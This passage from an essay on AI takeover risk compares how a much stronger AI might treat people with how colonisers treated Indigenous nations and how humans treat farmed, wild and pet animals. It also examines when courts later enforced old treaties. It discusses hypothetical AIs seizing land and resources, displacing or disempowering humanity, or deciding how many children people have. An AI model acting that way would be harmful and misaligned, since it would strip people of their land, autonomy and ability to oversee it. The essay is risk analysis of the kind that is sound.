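Assadi expects the outcome to depend on how suddenly the two sides meet and how large the gap between them is. He thinks people are most at risk if a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs appears all at once, as the British did in Tasmania. He puts the chance of something like human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 percent if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not.

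The size of the technological gap probably matters, but the cases suggest that the conqueror's aim matters at least as much. The Cherokee had generations to narrow the gap, and the United States removed them anyway. Britain ruled India and Tasmania in the same decades and had a technological lead in both, but India had millions of farmers to tax, while Tasmania had good pasture and few people. Population density, technology and motive vary together here, so the comparison cannot separate their effects cleanly.

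An AI that needed no human labour would have no use for an encomienda. It would also gain little by taxing human work, for the reasons already given. If it wanted anything from people, it would probably be land, energy and materials, so settlers are the closest match among these conquerors. It might want much less from people than settlers did if it could build in deserts or in space. But the colony wanted the whole of Tasmania cleared, so Robinson also removed the peoples of the west coast, even though sheep farmers had little interest in the land there.

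People would probably not face such an AI at first, because for some time AI would need human workers, officials and companies. It might treat them as Britain treated the princes. The cattle stations of northern Australia show what can happen when such a need ends. Settlers there took Aboriginal land but depended on Aboriginal stockmen, who worked for rations or very low pay. Whole communities went on living in their own country. In 1966 a federal tribunal ruled that the stockmen must receive equal wages from December 1968. Helicopters, trucks and fences were already reducing the stations' need for workers. Over the next few years many owners evicted the communities.

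## How humans treat animals

Animals have less leverage than any human group. The Aboriginal communities that station owners evicted could still protest, vote and go to court, which animals cannot do. A bull can kill a farmer, but cattle have never jointly refused to work or allied with a rival power. This is one reason writers on AI often compare humanity's future with that of animals.

How people treat an animal depends mostly on what they want from it. A farmer may raise rabbits for meat while his daughter keeps one as a pet and his neighbour shoots the wild ones that eat his lettuces. People use farmed animals, are fond of their pets, and mostly ignore wild animals or find them a nuisance. Each of these relationships suggests a different future for people living alongside a much stronger AI.

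### Farmed animals

People slaughtered about 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, roughly eleven for every person alive. The figure comes from Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which compiles United Nations data. The total rose 1.85 percent from the year before, about twice as fast as the human population. Most of the animals were chickens. Ducks came next at 4.2 billion, more than all the pigs, sheep and cows together. When people switch from beef to poultry, the number of animals killed rises steeply, because one cow supplies as much meat as well over a hundred chickens.

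Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* notes that such totals leave out the male chicks the egg industry kills. Males of the laying breeds produce no eggs and put on meat slowly, so most hatcheries kill them within a day or so of hatching, perhaps 7 billion a year.

Governments record fish catches by weight, not number. Fishcount, a fish welfare group, therefore divides the catch of each species by the estimated weight of one fish. It estimates that people caught an average of 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish a year from 2000 to 2019, about half of them for fishmeal and oil. That estimate leaves out illegal catches and fish that crews throw back dead. Fish farms killed roughly another 124 billion fish in 2019 (range 78 to 171 billion).

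About 74 percent of farmed land animals live on factory farms, which closely confine large numbers of animals. Green Queen reports estimates that put the total at about 23 billion animals at any one time. Breeders have selected meat chickens to grow so fast that they reach slaughter weight in about six weeks, and many go lame. A hen in a standard American cage has less floor space than a sheet of letter paper. A pregnant sow in a crate cannot turn around. *May the factory farms burn*, an essay by an opponent of the industry, quotes a description of farms where sows nurse between two rails that stop them from crushing their piglets in the cramped space. The piglets leave their mothers after three or four weeks instead of the natural fourteen, and farmers later fatten them in groups of fourteen in pens of ten square metres.

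Most wild-caught fish probably die by being crushed in the net, or by suffocating, freezing or being gutted alive on deck. Fishcount thinks their deaths usually take many minutes and sometimes hours.

A farmer who profits from his hens has some reason to treat them well, just as Olson's settled bandit has reason to build roads for his subjects, but his profit depends on the output of the whole shed. Suppose 10,000 hens in a shed lay 300 eggs each per year, for a total of 3 million. If the farmer crowds in 14,000 hens, more of them fall ill and the average drops to 270 eggs, but the shed now produces almost 3.8 million. He gains from crowding them as long as the extra eggs sell for more than the extra birds and feed cost. His encompassing interest therefore protects a hen only when the eggs lost to her suffering are worth more than it would cost to relieve it.

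### What the law asks of farmers

Every American state makes cruelty to animals a crime, but most states exempt customary farming practices. A practice is customary if most producers follow it, so the industry largely sets its own legal standard. Farmers routinely castrate piglets without pain relief, for example, but a person who did this to a puppy could go to prison.

The main U.S. federal law on animal welfare does not cover animals raised for food. The Humane Methods of Slaughter Act of 1958 requires slaughterhouses to make cattle, sheep, pigs, horses "and other livestock" insensible to pain before killing them, with an exception for religious slaughter. The Department of Agriculture has decided that poultry are not livestock, which excludes more than nine billion birds a year, the great majority of the land animals that Americans slaughter. The birds had no standing to sue, but consumers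 and slaughterhouse workers challenged the department's reading. In 2009 a federal appeals court dismissed their case without deciding whether the reading was correct. It held that they also lacked standing, because winning would not necessarily have remedied the harm to them.

European Union law goes further. The EU's treaties recognise animals as sentient beings, though they also require governments to respect religious rites and cultural traditions. Since 2012 the EU has banned bare wire cages for laying hens, but it still allows larger cages with a perch and a nest. Since 2013 it has limited sow stalls to the first four weeks of pregnancy and a short period around birth. Its slaughter rules cover poultry. After 1.4 million people signed a petition against cages, the European Commission promised in 2021 to propose a full ban by the end of 2023, but it missed that deadline.

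Wild fish have even less protection. Reducing Suffering's *One Trillion Fish* quotes the philosopher Peter Singer, who points out that no humane-slaughter rule covers fish killed at sea and that most places have none for farmed fish.

### Proposition 12

In 2018, California voters approved Proposition 12, one of the strictest American laws on farm animals. More than 7.5 million people voted for it, according to Humane World Action Fund (2026), a campaign group. The law requires farmers to give breeding pigs, veal calves and laying hens enough room to lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs and turn around. It also bans the sale in California of pork, veal and eggs from farms that don't meet this standard, wherever those farms are. It sets no housing rules for chickens raised for meat.

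California raises very little of the pork it eats, so most of the farms that had to change were in other states. Pork producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms across the country. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's law by five votes to four. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that companies selling in several states must normally obey the laws of each. The case was about what a state may demand of sellers, and nobody argued that pigs had rights.

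The industry then turned to Congress. In 2025 Representative Ashley Hinson introduced the Save Our Bacon Act, which would stop states from setting conditions on how farmers elsewhere raise their livestock. It would override local laws as well as state ones (Spotlight PA, 2026). House Republicans put nearly identical language into the 2026 farm bill, the large package that sets American farm and food-aid policy. The House passed that bill in April by 224 votes to 200, and in September the Senate agriculture committee approved its own version, without the override, by 12 votes to 11 (Amundson and Block, 2026). Both votes were on the whole bill, so they are a poor measure of how many legislators wanted the override.

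The Senate's rules helped to defeat the proposed override of state animal laws. The farm bill needed 60 of the Senate's 100 votes (Moynihan, *‘If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market’*, 2026), and dozens of Democratic senators had already written that they would not vote for such an override (The New Lede, *Controversial Farm Bill measure targeting state animal laws heads to Senate showdown*, 2026). In December negotiators reached a deal without it (Farm Policy News, *Farm Bill Deal Reached*, 2026). Congress had yet to vote on the deal on 6 December, when Humane World Action Fund's *Major victory for farmed animals* (2026) counted this as the fifth failed attempt since 2008 to override such protections. Fourteen other states have similar laws.

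Some of the law's defenders were making money from it. Joe Maxwell, a Missouri hog farmer interviewed by Moynihan, earns about 5 percent more for hogs he sells in California. Humane World Action Fund counted more than 5,300 farmers and producers who opposed the override. Brent Hershey, who raises pigs to the California standard, told Sentient that the dispute was "absolute civil war in the pig industry." The law seems to have passed because of moral concern, but once farmers had paid for new barns, some had a financial reason to keep it. The pigs benefited from a disagreement among people, much as Hume thought women gained when men failed to act together.

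People's moral concern for animals also weakens as protecting them gets more expensive. About 63 percent of California's voters approved Proposition 12, but in 2022 about the same share of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to end factory farming altogether. The Swiss proposal would have applied to imported food too.

### Wild animals

People have taken much of the land that wild animals once lived on, usually without considering them. Farms cover nearly half of the world's habitable land. People clear about 10.9 million hectares of forest a year, an area about the size of Cuba, though that is down from 17.6 million a year in the 1990s. Wild land mammals now weigh about 20 million tonnes in total, compared with roughly 390 million for people and 630 million for livestock.

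The Living Planet Index, which conservation groups use to track thousands of wildlife populations, fell by 73 percent between 1970 and 2020. That figure is the average percentage change across those populations, not the share of wild animals lost. A herd that shrinks from ten animals to one can count as much as a herd that shrinks from a million to a hundred thousand.

The International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the main list of endangered species, records about 160 bird species and more than 80 mammal species as extinct since 1500. By late 2025 it had assessed about 172,000 species of all kinds and considered more than 48,000 of them threatened.

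The dodo was a flightless bird that lived only on Mauritius, an island in the Indian Ocean that then had no human inhabitants. Dutch sailors landed there in 1598, and the bird was extinct within about a century. The sailors ate some dodos, but the rats, pigs and monkeys that came on their ships probably did more damage by eating eggs and competing for food. Nobody set out to exterminate the dodo, and probably nobody noticed when the last one died.

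Some species have recovered. Whalers had reduced the humpback whales of the western South Atlantic to about 450 by the 1950s, and there are now about 25,000. In 1982 the whaling nations voted to suspend commercial hunting of all large whales, when cheap substitutes had already replaced whale oil for most uses. The United States outside Alaska had 417 known nesting pairs of bald eagles in 1963. By 2019 it had more than 71,000, after the government banned the pesticide DDT and protected the birds and their nests. Many campaigners cared about the whales and eagles for their own sake, but by then people had to give up fairly little to spare them.

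In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that the Endangered Species Act, passed five years earlier, required the government to abandon a nearly finished dam in Tennessee on which it had spent more than $100 million. The dam threatened the snail darter, a fish about three inches long with no commercial value. For a short time, the government's own law made it protect a fish at great expense. The following year Congress exempted the dam from the act, and the reservoir flooded the stretch of river where the fish lived. The species survived because biologists had moved some of the fish to other rivers.

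A species can also lose protection when its population recovers. Europe had more than 21,000 wolves by 2022, up from about 12,000 a decade earlier. They killed more livestock, farmers complained, and in 2025 the EU downgraded the wolf's legal status, which made it easier for governments to allow hunting. In the United States, *Remove Section 12006 and Rep. Gosar's Amendment # 16 from Farm Bill*, a campaign page, describes a 2025 bill that would take the Mexican wolf off the endangered list. It also describes a proposal to let officials blame wolves for dead livestock on weaker evidence.

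### Pets and favoured species

People have generally given more protection to animals they like than to animals they find useful. Since 2014 every American state has treated some forms of animal cruelty as a felony, and most of these cases involve dogs, cats and horses. Congress banned the slaughter of dogs and cats for food in 2018. South Korea, where people have long eaten dogs, passed a law in 2024 that bans the dog meat trade from February 2027. Pigs do about as well as dogs on many tests of learning and memory, so the difference in how people treat them reflects affection more than the animals' abilities.

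Americans spend over $150 billion a year on their pets, but an animal's safety still depends on somebody wanting it. American shelters killed about 600,000 dogs and cats in 2024, down from millions a year in the 1970s. Affection can also cause harm. Many pugs struggle to breathe because breeders have given them the flat faces that buyers like. Even a well-loved dog has no say over whether it breeds, where it lives or when a vet ends its life. An AI that felt about people the way owners feel about pets might feed and house them well and still decide how many children they had.

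After cars spread, horses went from being mainly useful to being mainly liked. In If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that some of the remaining horses still had work to do and others had owners who loved them. They add that numbers would have fallen further if people could have bought artificial horses that were cheaper to keep, more affectionate and more fun to ride. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, they apply this to people, arguing that an AI would have to enjoy having humans around more than anything else it could make from the same materials. In the same piece, they expect the number of cows to collapse if laboratories learn to grow meat cheaply.

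The horse example leaves out how the numbers fell. Owners sent many horses to slaughter, but they also bred fewer foals. An AI that lost interest in people could likewise let the human population shrink over generations without killing anyone, which would be much less wrong than a massacre.

### Who can enforce or repeal these protections

People hold all the power to enforce, weaken or repeal these laws.

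| Protection | Who enforces it | Who can repeal or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| State cruelty laws | Local police and prosecutors | State legislatures |
| Humane Methods of Slaughter Act | Federal meat inspectors | Congress; the Department of Agriculture decides whether "livestock" includes poultry |
| EU rules on cages and slaughter | National governments, which the Commission can take to court | EU governments and the European Parliament |
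| Proposition 12 | California's officials and prosecutors | California's voters; Congress |
| Endangered Species Act | Federal wildlife agencies; private citizens can also sue | Congress; the agencies can take a species off the list |

In 2022 campaigners asked New York's highest court to release an elephant called Happy from the Bronx Zoo. They relied on habeas corpus, the procedure that lets a prisoner challenge unlawful detention. The court refused by five votes to two, ruling that the procedure protects only human beings. Even if Happy had won, she would have depended on people to bring the case, decide it and move her out of the zoo.

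### Dodos, hens and thieves

*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives the simplest argument from animals: humans dominate other species because they think and coordinate better, so an AI that did both better than humans would dominate humans. The paper includes two replies. The first is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but do not rule over them. The second is that human power may come less from individual brains than from culture, the knowledge that people store and pass on. The second reply is probably right, but it is not very reassuring, because AI systems learn from that same knowledge and can share what they learn faster than people can.

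The argument from dominance is about who will be stronger, not how the stronger party will behave. Yudkowsky and Soares try to fill that gap by remarking that nobody respected the dodo's property, but no dodo could claim property, so the sailors never had to decide whether to respect a claim. The dodo's extinction is better evidence of how a stronger party destroys something it has hardly noticed.

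Yudkowsky and Soares use hens to make a stronger argument against the hope that an AI would leave human property alone for fear that other AIs would see it as a thief and stop dealing with it. In the If Anyone Builds It supplement, they write that nobody who saw a man take eggs from a hen in his own barn would think him a thief. If he took them from a neighbour's barn, he would be a thief, but his victim would be the neighbour, not the hen. People have kept strict property rules for thousands of years while leaving animals out of them entirely, and their trust in one another has not suffered.

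People sometimes judge a man by how he treats animals. If he tortured a hen, his neighbours would worry about what else he might do, and the FBI has collected figures on animal cruelty since 2016 partly because of its link with violence against people. Taking the hen's eggs alarms no one, because it is normal. Similarly, an AI's reputation might suffer if it robbed people when other AIs thought that abnormal. But if the other AIs had never included people in their rules, they would learn nothing from the theft about how that AI would treat them.

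### Whether talking would help

Dodos and hens could not bargain, and Grace thinks people do not trade with ants mainly because ants cannot bargain either. To show that ants could do useful work, she estimates what it would cost to hire them. A colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 as sugar, so she supposes the colony would work for $5 a day. Some ants can strip about 70 grams of meat a day from a carcass, and she guesses that a small cafeteria drops about 50 grams of crumbs. By these estimates, ants could clean the cafeteria's floor for $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

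People and wild animals sometimes trade where they can signal to each other. In Mozambique, honey-hunters make a special call to attract birds called greater honeyguides, which lead them to bees' nests and eat the wax the hunters leave behind. In one experiment, the call raised the hunters' chance of finding a nest with a bird's help from about one in six to more than half. Macaques at a temple in Bali steal tourists' phones and sunglasses and return them for food. These trades are small, and people set the terms of some of them. In Tanzania, Hadza honey-hunters often burn or bury the wax so that the honeyguide stays hungry and leads them to another nest.

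Grace raises a difficulty for her own argument. Ants can do things people cannot, but AI systems may eventually do everything people can, so people might be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to people. She also suggests that a being with no skills can add value by moving out of the way, so that nobody has to kill it. Her example of a deal simple enough for ants is "go over there and we won't kill you". The United States offered a similar deal to the Cherokee, who were fully able to understand it.

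Barnett agrees with Grace that communication is the crucial difference. In an online exchange, he argued that animals' inability to negotiate largely explains why people exploit them. A critic replied that slave owners in North America could talk to the people they enslaved, and that newborn babies and severely disabled adults cannot negotiate but still get care and legal protection. The critic thought people exploit animals because they benefit and have the power to, and that they make up moral excuses afterwards. Barnett answered that he had never claimed communication was enough. He said it makes peaceful trade possible, but whether the stronger party chooses trade depends on laws, customs and economic incentives.

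Barnett's reply is fair, but it leaves much less reason for reassurance. Speech may even have made enslaved people more profitable, because owners could give them complicated orders. Babies do not need to bargain because their parents love them and adults can act for them in court. What the stronger party wants also matters. A talking hen could offer eggs in return for a larger shed, but a talking steer would have nothing to offer for its life, because the farmer wants its body. People whose land an AI wanted would be in a position closer to the steer's, unless they could live well somewhere else.

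### The case for comparing people with wild animals

Other participants in these debates think people would be more like wild animals than farmed ones. Farmers cause suffering as a side effect of getting something valuable from animals. An AI that could do everything for itself would have no use for people's meat or labour, so it would have no reason to cage them. On this view, people's survival would depend on how much the AI had to give up to leave them alone. In one online exchange, a commenter argued that humans have spared only the species that did not compete with them for anything valuable, or that they could not wipe out, and have only recently begun to protect animals for the animals' sake. Another answered that an AI would give up little by sparing humanity but a lot by letting it control much of the universe's resources, so people might survive but have little power.

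Hatcheries kill male chicks because they are useless and would cost money to feed, which complicates the idea that useless animals are safer. But the chicks exist only because people want hens, and they depend on people for food from the day they hatch, while a wild bird that people have no use for can feed itself. People who relied on an AI for food and electricity would be in the chicks' position once it no longer needed them.

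Bees offer a more hopeful comparison. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* argues that people have a reason to improve the welfare of bees, because pollination is valuable and hard to replace, and that an AI might likewise find people worth looking after. Beekeepers feed their honeybees and treat them for disease. They also truck most of America's commercial hives to California's almond orchards every winter, and in the year to April 2025 they lost more than half their colonies. They replace lost colonies by splitting surviving hives or buying new bees, so they care about the number of working hives, much as the egg farmer cares about his shed's output. The thousands of wild bee species get much less help.

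Wild animals are probably the closest match for people who were no longer useful to an AI but could still support themselves. Nature reserves and other protected areas cover about 17 percent of the world's land, and a disproportionate share of them are on high, steep or remote ground that farmers did not want. An AI might also leave people the land it valued least, but that could be different land. Many deserts that farmers left to wildlife, for example, are among the best places for solar panels.

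## Treaty rights revived by courts and tribunals

Since the 1970s, courts and tribunals have enforced several treaty promises to Indigenous nations that governments had ignored for a century or more. The nations had gained no military power in the meantime, so these cases come closer than the frontier treaties did to a stronger party respecting a weaker one without needing to.

### Half the salmon

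In 1854 and 1855, Native nations around Puget Sound signed treaties that gave the United States most of what is now western Washington. They kept the right to fish at their usual places "in common with the citizens of the Territory", as quoted by the US Department of Justice. Salmon were plentiful then, and there were few settlers. Canneries and commercial fleets later took most of the catch, and the state arrested Native people who broke its fishing rules. By the early 1970s, tribal members were catching about 5 percent of the salmon.

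In the 1960s, tribes in Washington State began to hold "fish-ins", at which they broke the state's fishing rules in front of reporters. Officers arrested Billy Frank Jr., a Nisqually fisherman who led many of the protests, more than 50 times. The federal government sued the state on the tribes' behalf in 1970, and on 12 February 1974 Judge George Boldt ruled that the treaty phrase "in common with" meant an equal share. The tribes, whose members made up less than 1 percent of the state's population, could take up to half of the harvestable fish, meaning those not needed for spawning, that passed their traditional fishing places. If 40,000 salmon in a run of 100,000 had to spawn, 60,000 were harvestable and the tribes could take up to 30,000.

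Many other fishermen defied the ruling, and some burned Judge Boldt in effigy. Washington's supreme court threw out regulations that divided the catch evenly. It held in 1977 that the fisheries department could make rules to conserve fish but not to correct social imbalances, according to ELR's *Washington State Commercial Passenger Fishing Vessel Ass'n v. Tollefson*. The federal court then took over much of the management of the fishery. In July 1979 the US Supreme Court upheld most of Boldt's decision.

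The tribes now manage the fishery jointly with the state. In 2018 a tied Supreme Court vote left in place an order that Washington replace hundreds of road culverts that block salmon, at a cost of several billion dollars. But the runs have shrunk since 1974, so half of the catch is worth less than it was. In June 2025 President Trump withdrew the government from an agreement to restore Columbia River salmon, which his predecessor had made with four tribes that hold similar treaties. He could do that with a memorandum, but ending the treaty right would take an act of Congress.

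### Eastern Oklahoma

The United States removed the Creek Nation from Georgia and Alabama in the same decade as the Cherokee. An estimated 3,500 of 15,000 Creeks died on the way (The Intercept, 2020). Treaties guaranteed the Creeks new land in the west in return for leaving. Congress later divided that land into private allotments, and most of it passed to outsiders. After Oklahoma became a state in 1907, its officials acted as if the reservation no longer existed.

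Jimcy McGirt, a Seminole man whom Oklahoma had convicted of sexually abusing a child, argued that the state had no power to try him because the crime took place on the Creek reservation. The Supreme Court agreed, five to four, in *McGirt v. Oklahoma* on 9 July 2020. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that only Congress could end a reservation, and that it had never passed a law ending the Creek one. The reservation includes most of Tulsa. Oklahoma's courts soon applied the same reasoning to the Cherokee and several other nations, whose reservations together cover more than 40 percent of the state.

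The ruling decided which government could prosecute Native defendants. It did not change who owned the land, so no homeowner in Tulsa lost a house. Chief Justice John Roberts nevertheless warned in his dissent, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, that the ruling would "destabilize" the state's justice system and might undo decades of convictions.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had voted with Gorsuch, died two months later, and Trump appointed Amy Coney Barrett to replace her. In *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta*, in June 2022, Barrett and the four *McGirt* dissenters ruled that states may prosecute non-Native people for crimes against Native people on reservations. Federal and tribal officials had long understood that states needed Congress's authorization to do so. In July 2025, Oklahoma's supreme court also refused to extend *McGirt* beyond criminal law, and let the state tax the income of Alicia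 Stroble, a Creek citizen who lived and worked on the reservation. Replacing one judge was enough to narrow what the treaties meant in practice, although the treaties themselves had not changed.

### The Treaty of Waitangi

In 1840 more than 500 Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with the British Crown (the government acting under the monarch). The English text gave Britain sovereignty and guaranteed Māori undisturbed possession of their lands, forests and fisheries. In the Māori text, which nearly all the chiefs signed, they gave up something closer to the right to govern than to sovereignty, and kept full authority over their lands and treasures. Māori then outnumbered settlers by perhaps forty to one.

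Within twenty years the two populations were about equal. In the 1860s the Crown fought Māori who resisted land sales, then confiscated more than a million hectares, some of it from tribes that had not fought. Te Ara, the country's official encyclopedia, also lists among the causes of Māori land loss cheap government purchases and the Native Land Court, which turned tribal land into individual shares that buyers could acquire one at a time. In 1877 the chief justice dismissed the treaty as "a simple nullity". Māori kept petitioning, and in the mid-twentieth century a few tribes received payments that were tiny compared with their losses.

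As Māori moved to the cities, their protests became harder to ignore. In 1975 thousands marched the length of the North Island to Parliament, which that year set up the Waitangi Tribunal to hear complaints about breaches of the treaty. At first the Tribunal could consider only new breaches, but in 1985 Parliament let it hear claims dating back to 1840. The Tribunal can usually only recommend a remedy, but in 1987 the Court of Appeal stopped the government from transferring large amounts of land to state-owned companies without protecting Māori claims. The court could do this because Parliament had written the treaty's principles into the law on those companies. Parliament then gave the Tribunal power to order the return of some of that land. Māori now had statutory leverage, because the government could not easily sell its assets until it had dealt with their claims.

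Most claims end in a negotiated settlement that Parliament passes into law. Settlements usually include an apology, money, and some land or a say in managing it. The Waikato-Tainui tribes, who had lost nearly 500,000 hectares to confiscation, settled in 1995 for NZ$170 million in land and cash. They valued their losses at about NZ$12 billion, so the settlement covered around 1.4 percent of them. Te Tai's *What are Treaty settlements and why are they needed?* counts 86 settlements by January 2023, worth a total of NZ$2.6 billion. That would pay for about two months of the country's state pensions, according to Te Tai's *Treaty Settlement Stories*. Estimates of the total loss are rough, but one from the 1990s exceeded NZ$80 billion.

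Settlements have continued at this scale. On 3 September 2026 Parliament passed one for Ngāti Ruapani mai Waikaremoana, whose villages the Crown had burned. The New Zealand Government's *Crown settles with Ngāti Ruapani mai Waikaremoana* (2026) lists NZ$24 million and the addition of about 12,000 hectares to Te Urewera, a former national park that is now a legal person. On the same day a group of Whanganui tribes received NZ$30 million, another NZ$15.5 million for cultural revival, and 27 sites. Ngāpuhi, the largest tribe, is still negotiating. One part of it signed terms for the talks only in December 2025, according to Te Tari Whakatau's *12-Month Progress Report* (2026).

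The same Parliament could undo much of this. In November 2024 ACT, a small party in the governing coalition, introduced a Treaty Principles Bill that would have redefined the treaty's principles for use in law. Its supporters wanted every citizen to have the same rights, while its opponents thought it would erase what the chiefs had kept in 1840. More than 40,000 people protested outside Parliament, according to the BBC's *New Zealand rejects rights bill after widespread outrage*. Waiwiri-Smith reported in The Spinoff that 8 percent of the 307,000 written submissions supported the bill. Parliament rejected it on 10 April 2025 by 112 votes to 11.

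Narrower changes have made more progress. In October 2025 Parliament made it harder for Māori to win customary title to the foreshore and seabed, and applied the stricter test to cases that courts had decided since July 2024. The NZ Herald reported that the Tribunal had warned that the policy was a gross breach of the treaty. In February 2026 the cabinet agreed to repeal or weaken references to the treaty in 19 laws. The National Party's *Ensuring Treaty references are consistent* (2026) defends this as a way to make the law predictable, because some of those laws require officials to "give effect to" the treaty and others only to "have regard to" it. The Waitangi Tribunal (2026) replied in July that ministers had shown no evidence of a problem and had not consulted Māori. It also objected that the affected clauses would require officials, at most, to "take into account" the treaty.

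The government said it would continue with the changes, although its minister admitted that they would not become law before the November election (Te Ao Māori News, 2026). Three bills on treaty references appeared in Parliament in September (Tukaki, 2026, *MAD END-OF-TERM TIRITI DASH*). Two of the three governing parties, ACT and New Zealand First, also campaigned to abolish the Waitangi Tribunal (Otago Daily Times, *ACT reveals plan to end Waitangi Tribunal* and *New Zealand First announces plan to abolish Waitangi Tribunal*). The coalition won exactly half of the 130 seats, so it needs the support of a small party, Opportunity, to govern (MacManus, 2026, *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?*).

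### Four dollars a year

In 1850 the Anishinaabe, who lived north of Lakes Huron and Superior, gave up a vast territory to the Crown in two agreements, the Robinson treaties. In return, the Crown promised each community a yearly payment, or annuity, forever. The annuity would rise if the land earned enough for the Crown to pay more without a loss. The Crown did not have to pay more than one pound per person, then worth four dollars, but it could choose to. The annuity reached four dollars in 1875 and stayed there for the next century and a half, while companies took great quantities of nickel, copper and timber from the territory.

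The Lake Superior communities sued in 2001 and the Lake Huron communities in 2014. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court of Canada, neither the federal government nor Ontario denied that it had long been in breach. The two governments had agreed in 2023 to pay the Lake Huron communities C$10 billion for past breaches, half each. On 26 July 2024 the court ruled unanimously that the Crown must consider from time to time whether it can afford to raise the annuity, and must use its discretion "liberally, justly, and in accordance with the honour of the Crown" (Supreme Court of Canada, *Case in Brief*, 2024). The court recalled an old image of the alliance as a ship chained to a tree, in which either side could tug on the chain when it needed help, and wrote that the Anishinaabe had been tugging for some 150 years (quoted in Bankes, *Restoule*).

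The court did not, however, adopt the trial judge's view that the treaties promised a fair share of what the Crown earned from the land. It left the amount to negotiation. If the Lake Superior communities and the two governments could not agree, the governments would set the amount themselves, subject to court review, according to Law360's *SCC’s 9-0 judgment on interpreting historic treaties a big win*. The talks failed, the governments set the figure at C$3.6 billion in January 2025, and the communities went back to court to challenge it.

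### A case without a treaty

Britain signed no treaty with Aboriginal people or Torres Strait Islanders. Australian law treated the continent as if nobody had owned it before the British came. In 1982 Eddie Mabo and four other people from Mer, a small island in the Torres Strait, asked the courts to recognise that their families owned their gardens and fishing places. Queensland's parliament responded in 1985 with a law declaring that any such rights had ended in 1879, without compensation. The High Court struck that law down in 1988 because it conflicted with a federal ban on racial discrimination.

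On 3 June 1992, five months after Mabo died, the High Court ruled by six votes to one that the islanders' rights had survived British annexation. Such rights, which judges call native title, come from a people's own laws and customs. A people keeps them if it has maintained its connection with the land and no government has validly given the land to someone else. Native title holders therefore could not claim a farm or house plot that the Crown had sold outright. Parliament set up a system for claims in 1993, and courts have since recognised native title over more than 40 percent of Australia, mostly in the north and the dry interior. Much of this native title is a right to hunt, camp and hold ceremonies on land that cattle companies also use.

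In March 2025 Australia's High Court ruled that the federal government may owe compensation for native title that it extinguished in the Northern Territory from 1911 onwards. The Gumatj clan, which brought the case over a bauxite mine, has sought up to A$700 million. In November 2025 Victoria signed the country's first treaty with Aboriginal people, which gives them a permanent elected body to advise on laws that affect them. The state's opposition voted against the treaty and promised to repeal it. Queensland had abandoned its treaty plans a year earlier, after a change of government.

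### What had to be in place

A written promise gave judges something to enforce that the stronger party had already accepted. The claimants in Mabo won without one, but they won less than claimants who had one. Because Australia had never promised to leave the land alone, the High Court held that governments had been entitled to grant it to others, and that most people who lost land before the Racial Discrimination Act 1975 had no claim to compensation. The palawa at Wybalenna had only a spoken promise from Robinson, and historians still disagree about whether it was a treaty.

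*Independent judges* have to be willing to rule against the people who appoint and pay them. Federal judges in the United States serve for life, but Washington State's judges have to win elections, and in the 1970s most of the voters who cared about salmon opposed Boldt's ruling. Nobody can show that this decided the votes of the state's supreme court, but the tribes did much better in federal court.

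Claimants who win in court get the fish or money they are owed when the majority wants its own law obeyed. The Cherokee lacked such a majority when Georgia ignored their victory in *Worcester v. Georgia*. In the 1970s most people in Washington State were hardly more sympathetic to the tribes, but the federal government enforced Boldt's orders, and few Americans elsewhere wanted a state to be able to defy a federal court. Judges and voters had also become less willing to excuse what their ancestors had done. Support for courts in general may matter more than sympathy for the claimants, since it also protects people the majority does not particularly like.

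*Organised claimants* have to keep insisting on the promise, find the documents and pay for lawyers, often for decades. From 1927 to 1951, Canada could imprison anyone who raised money for a First Nation's claim without the government's permission. The Anishinaabe had complained about their annuities since the nineteenth century, but while this law was in force they could not have mounted a case like the one they won in 2024, which began half a century after the ban ended.

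The last condition is *a modest cost to the majority*. The Oneida, one of the Haudenosaunee nations, met the other four conditions and still lost. In 1795 New York bought about 100,000 acres from them without the federal treaty that Congress had required for such purchases since 1790. The Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that they could sue over the sale. But when they bought some of the land back and claimed the right to govern it, the court ruled against them in 2005 by eight votes to one, because they had waited so long and other people had built their lives there. It did so even though no court would have heard their claim for most of the two centuries since the sale. A lower court soon used the same reasoning to cancel an award of nearly $248 million to the neighbouring Cayuga.

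### Whether the rights returned only because they were cheap

A sceptic can argue from the Oneida case that governments in all these cases took the land when they wanted it, waited until settlers had filled it, and began to honour their promises once they had little left to give up. The evidence for this is strong. The Lakota could get money for the Black Hills but could not get the land back. Since 1993, New Zealand has barred the Waitangi Tribunal from recommending the return of most privately owned land, and the Crown makes up its settlements largely from property it no longer needs. In Australia, native title is rarest in the areas where most people live.

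The larger sums do not clearly refute the sceptic. The federal half of the Lake Huron settlement, C$5 billion, is about 1 percent of the Canadian government's annual spending. Some fishermen lost their livelihoods because of Boldt's ruling, but most Washington residents did not catch salmon for a living. The ruling is still an awkward case for the sceptic, because the state fought it for years and now has to pay for the culverts too.

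Low cost does not fully explain these revivals, though, because many of the promises had always been cheap to keep. If 5,000 Anishinaabe were entitled to the annuity in the late nineteenth century, doubling it to eight dollars would have cost Canada $20,000 a year. The Crown still left it at four dollars for almost 150 years. It began to pay more after claimants had organised and judges had started to read old treaties generously. A modest cost therefore seems close to necessary for a revival, but far from sufficient. The history of the annuity should discourage anyone who hopes that a very rich AI would respect human rights because doing so would take so little of its wealth.

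Two Canadian rulings from 2025 concern claims that would cost more to honour. In August, a British Columbia court declared that the Cowichan Tribes hold title to about 800 acres of Richmond, a suburb of Vancouver, including privately owned land. The tribes had not asked the court to evict anyone, but the ruling alarmed homeowners and lenders, and the province appealed. But in December, New Brunswick's court of appeal held, in a case involving a claim by the Wolastoqey Nation, that courts could not declare such title over land owned by private companies. If higher courts uphold the Cowichan ruling and governments comply, the sceptic's position will be harder to defend.

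### Who decided

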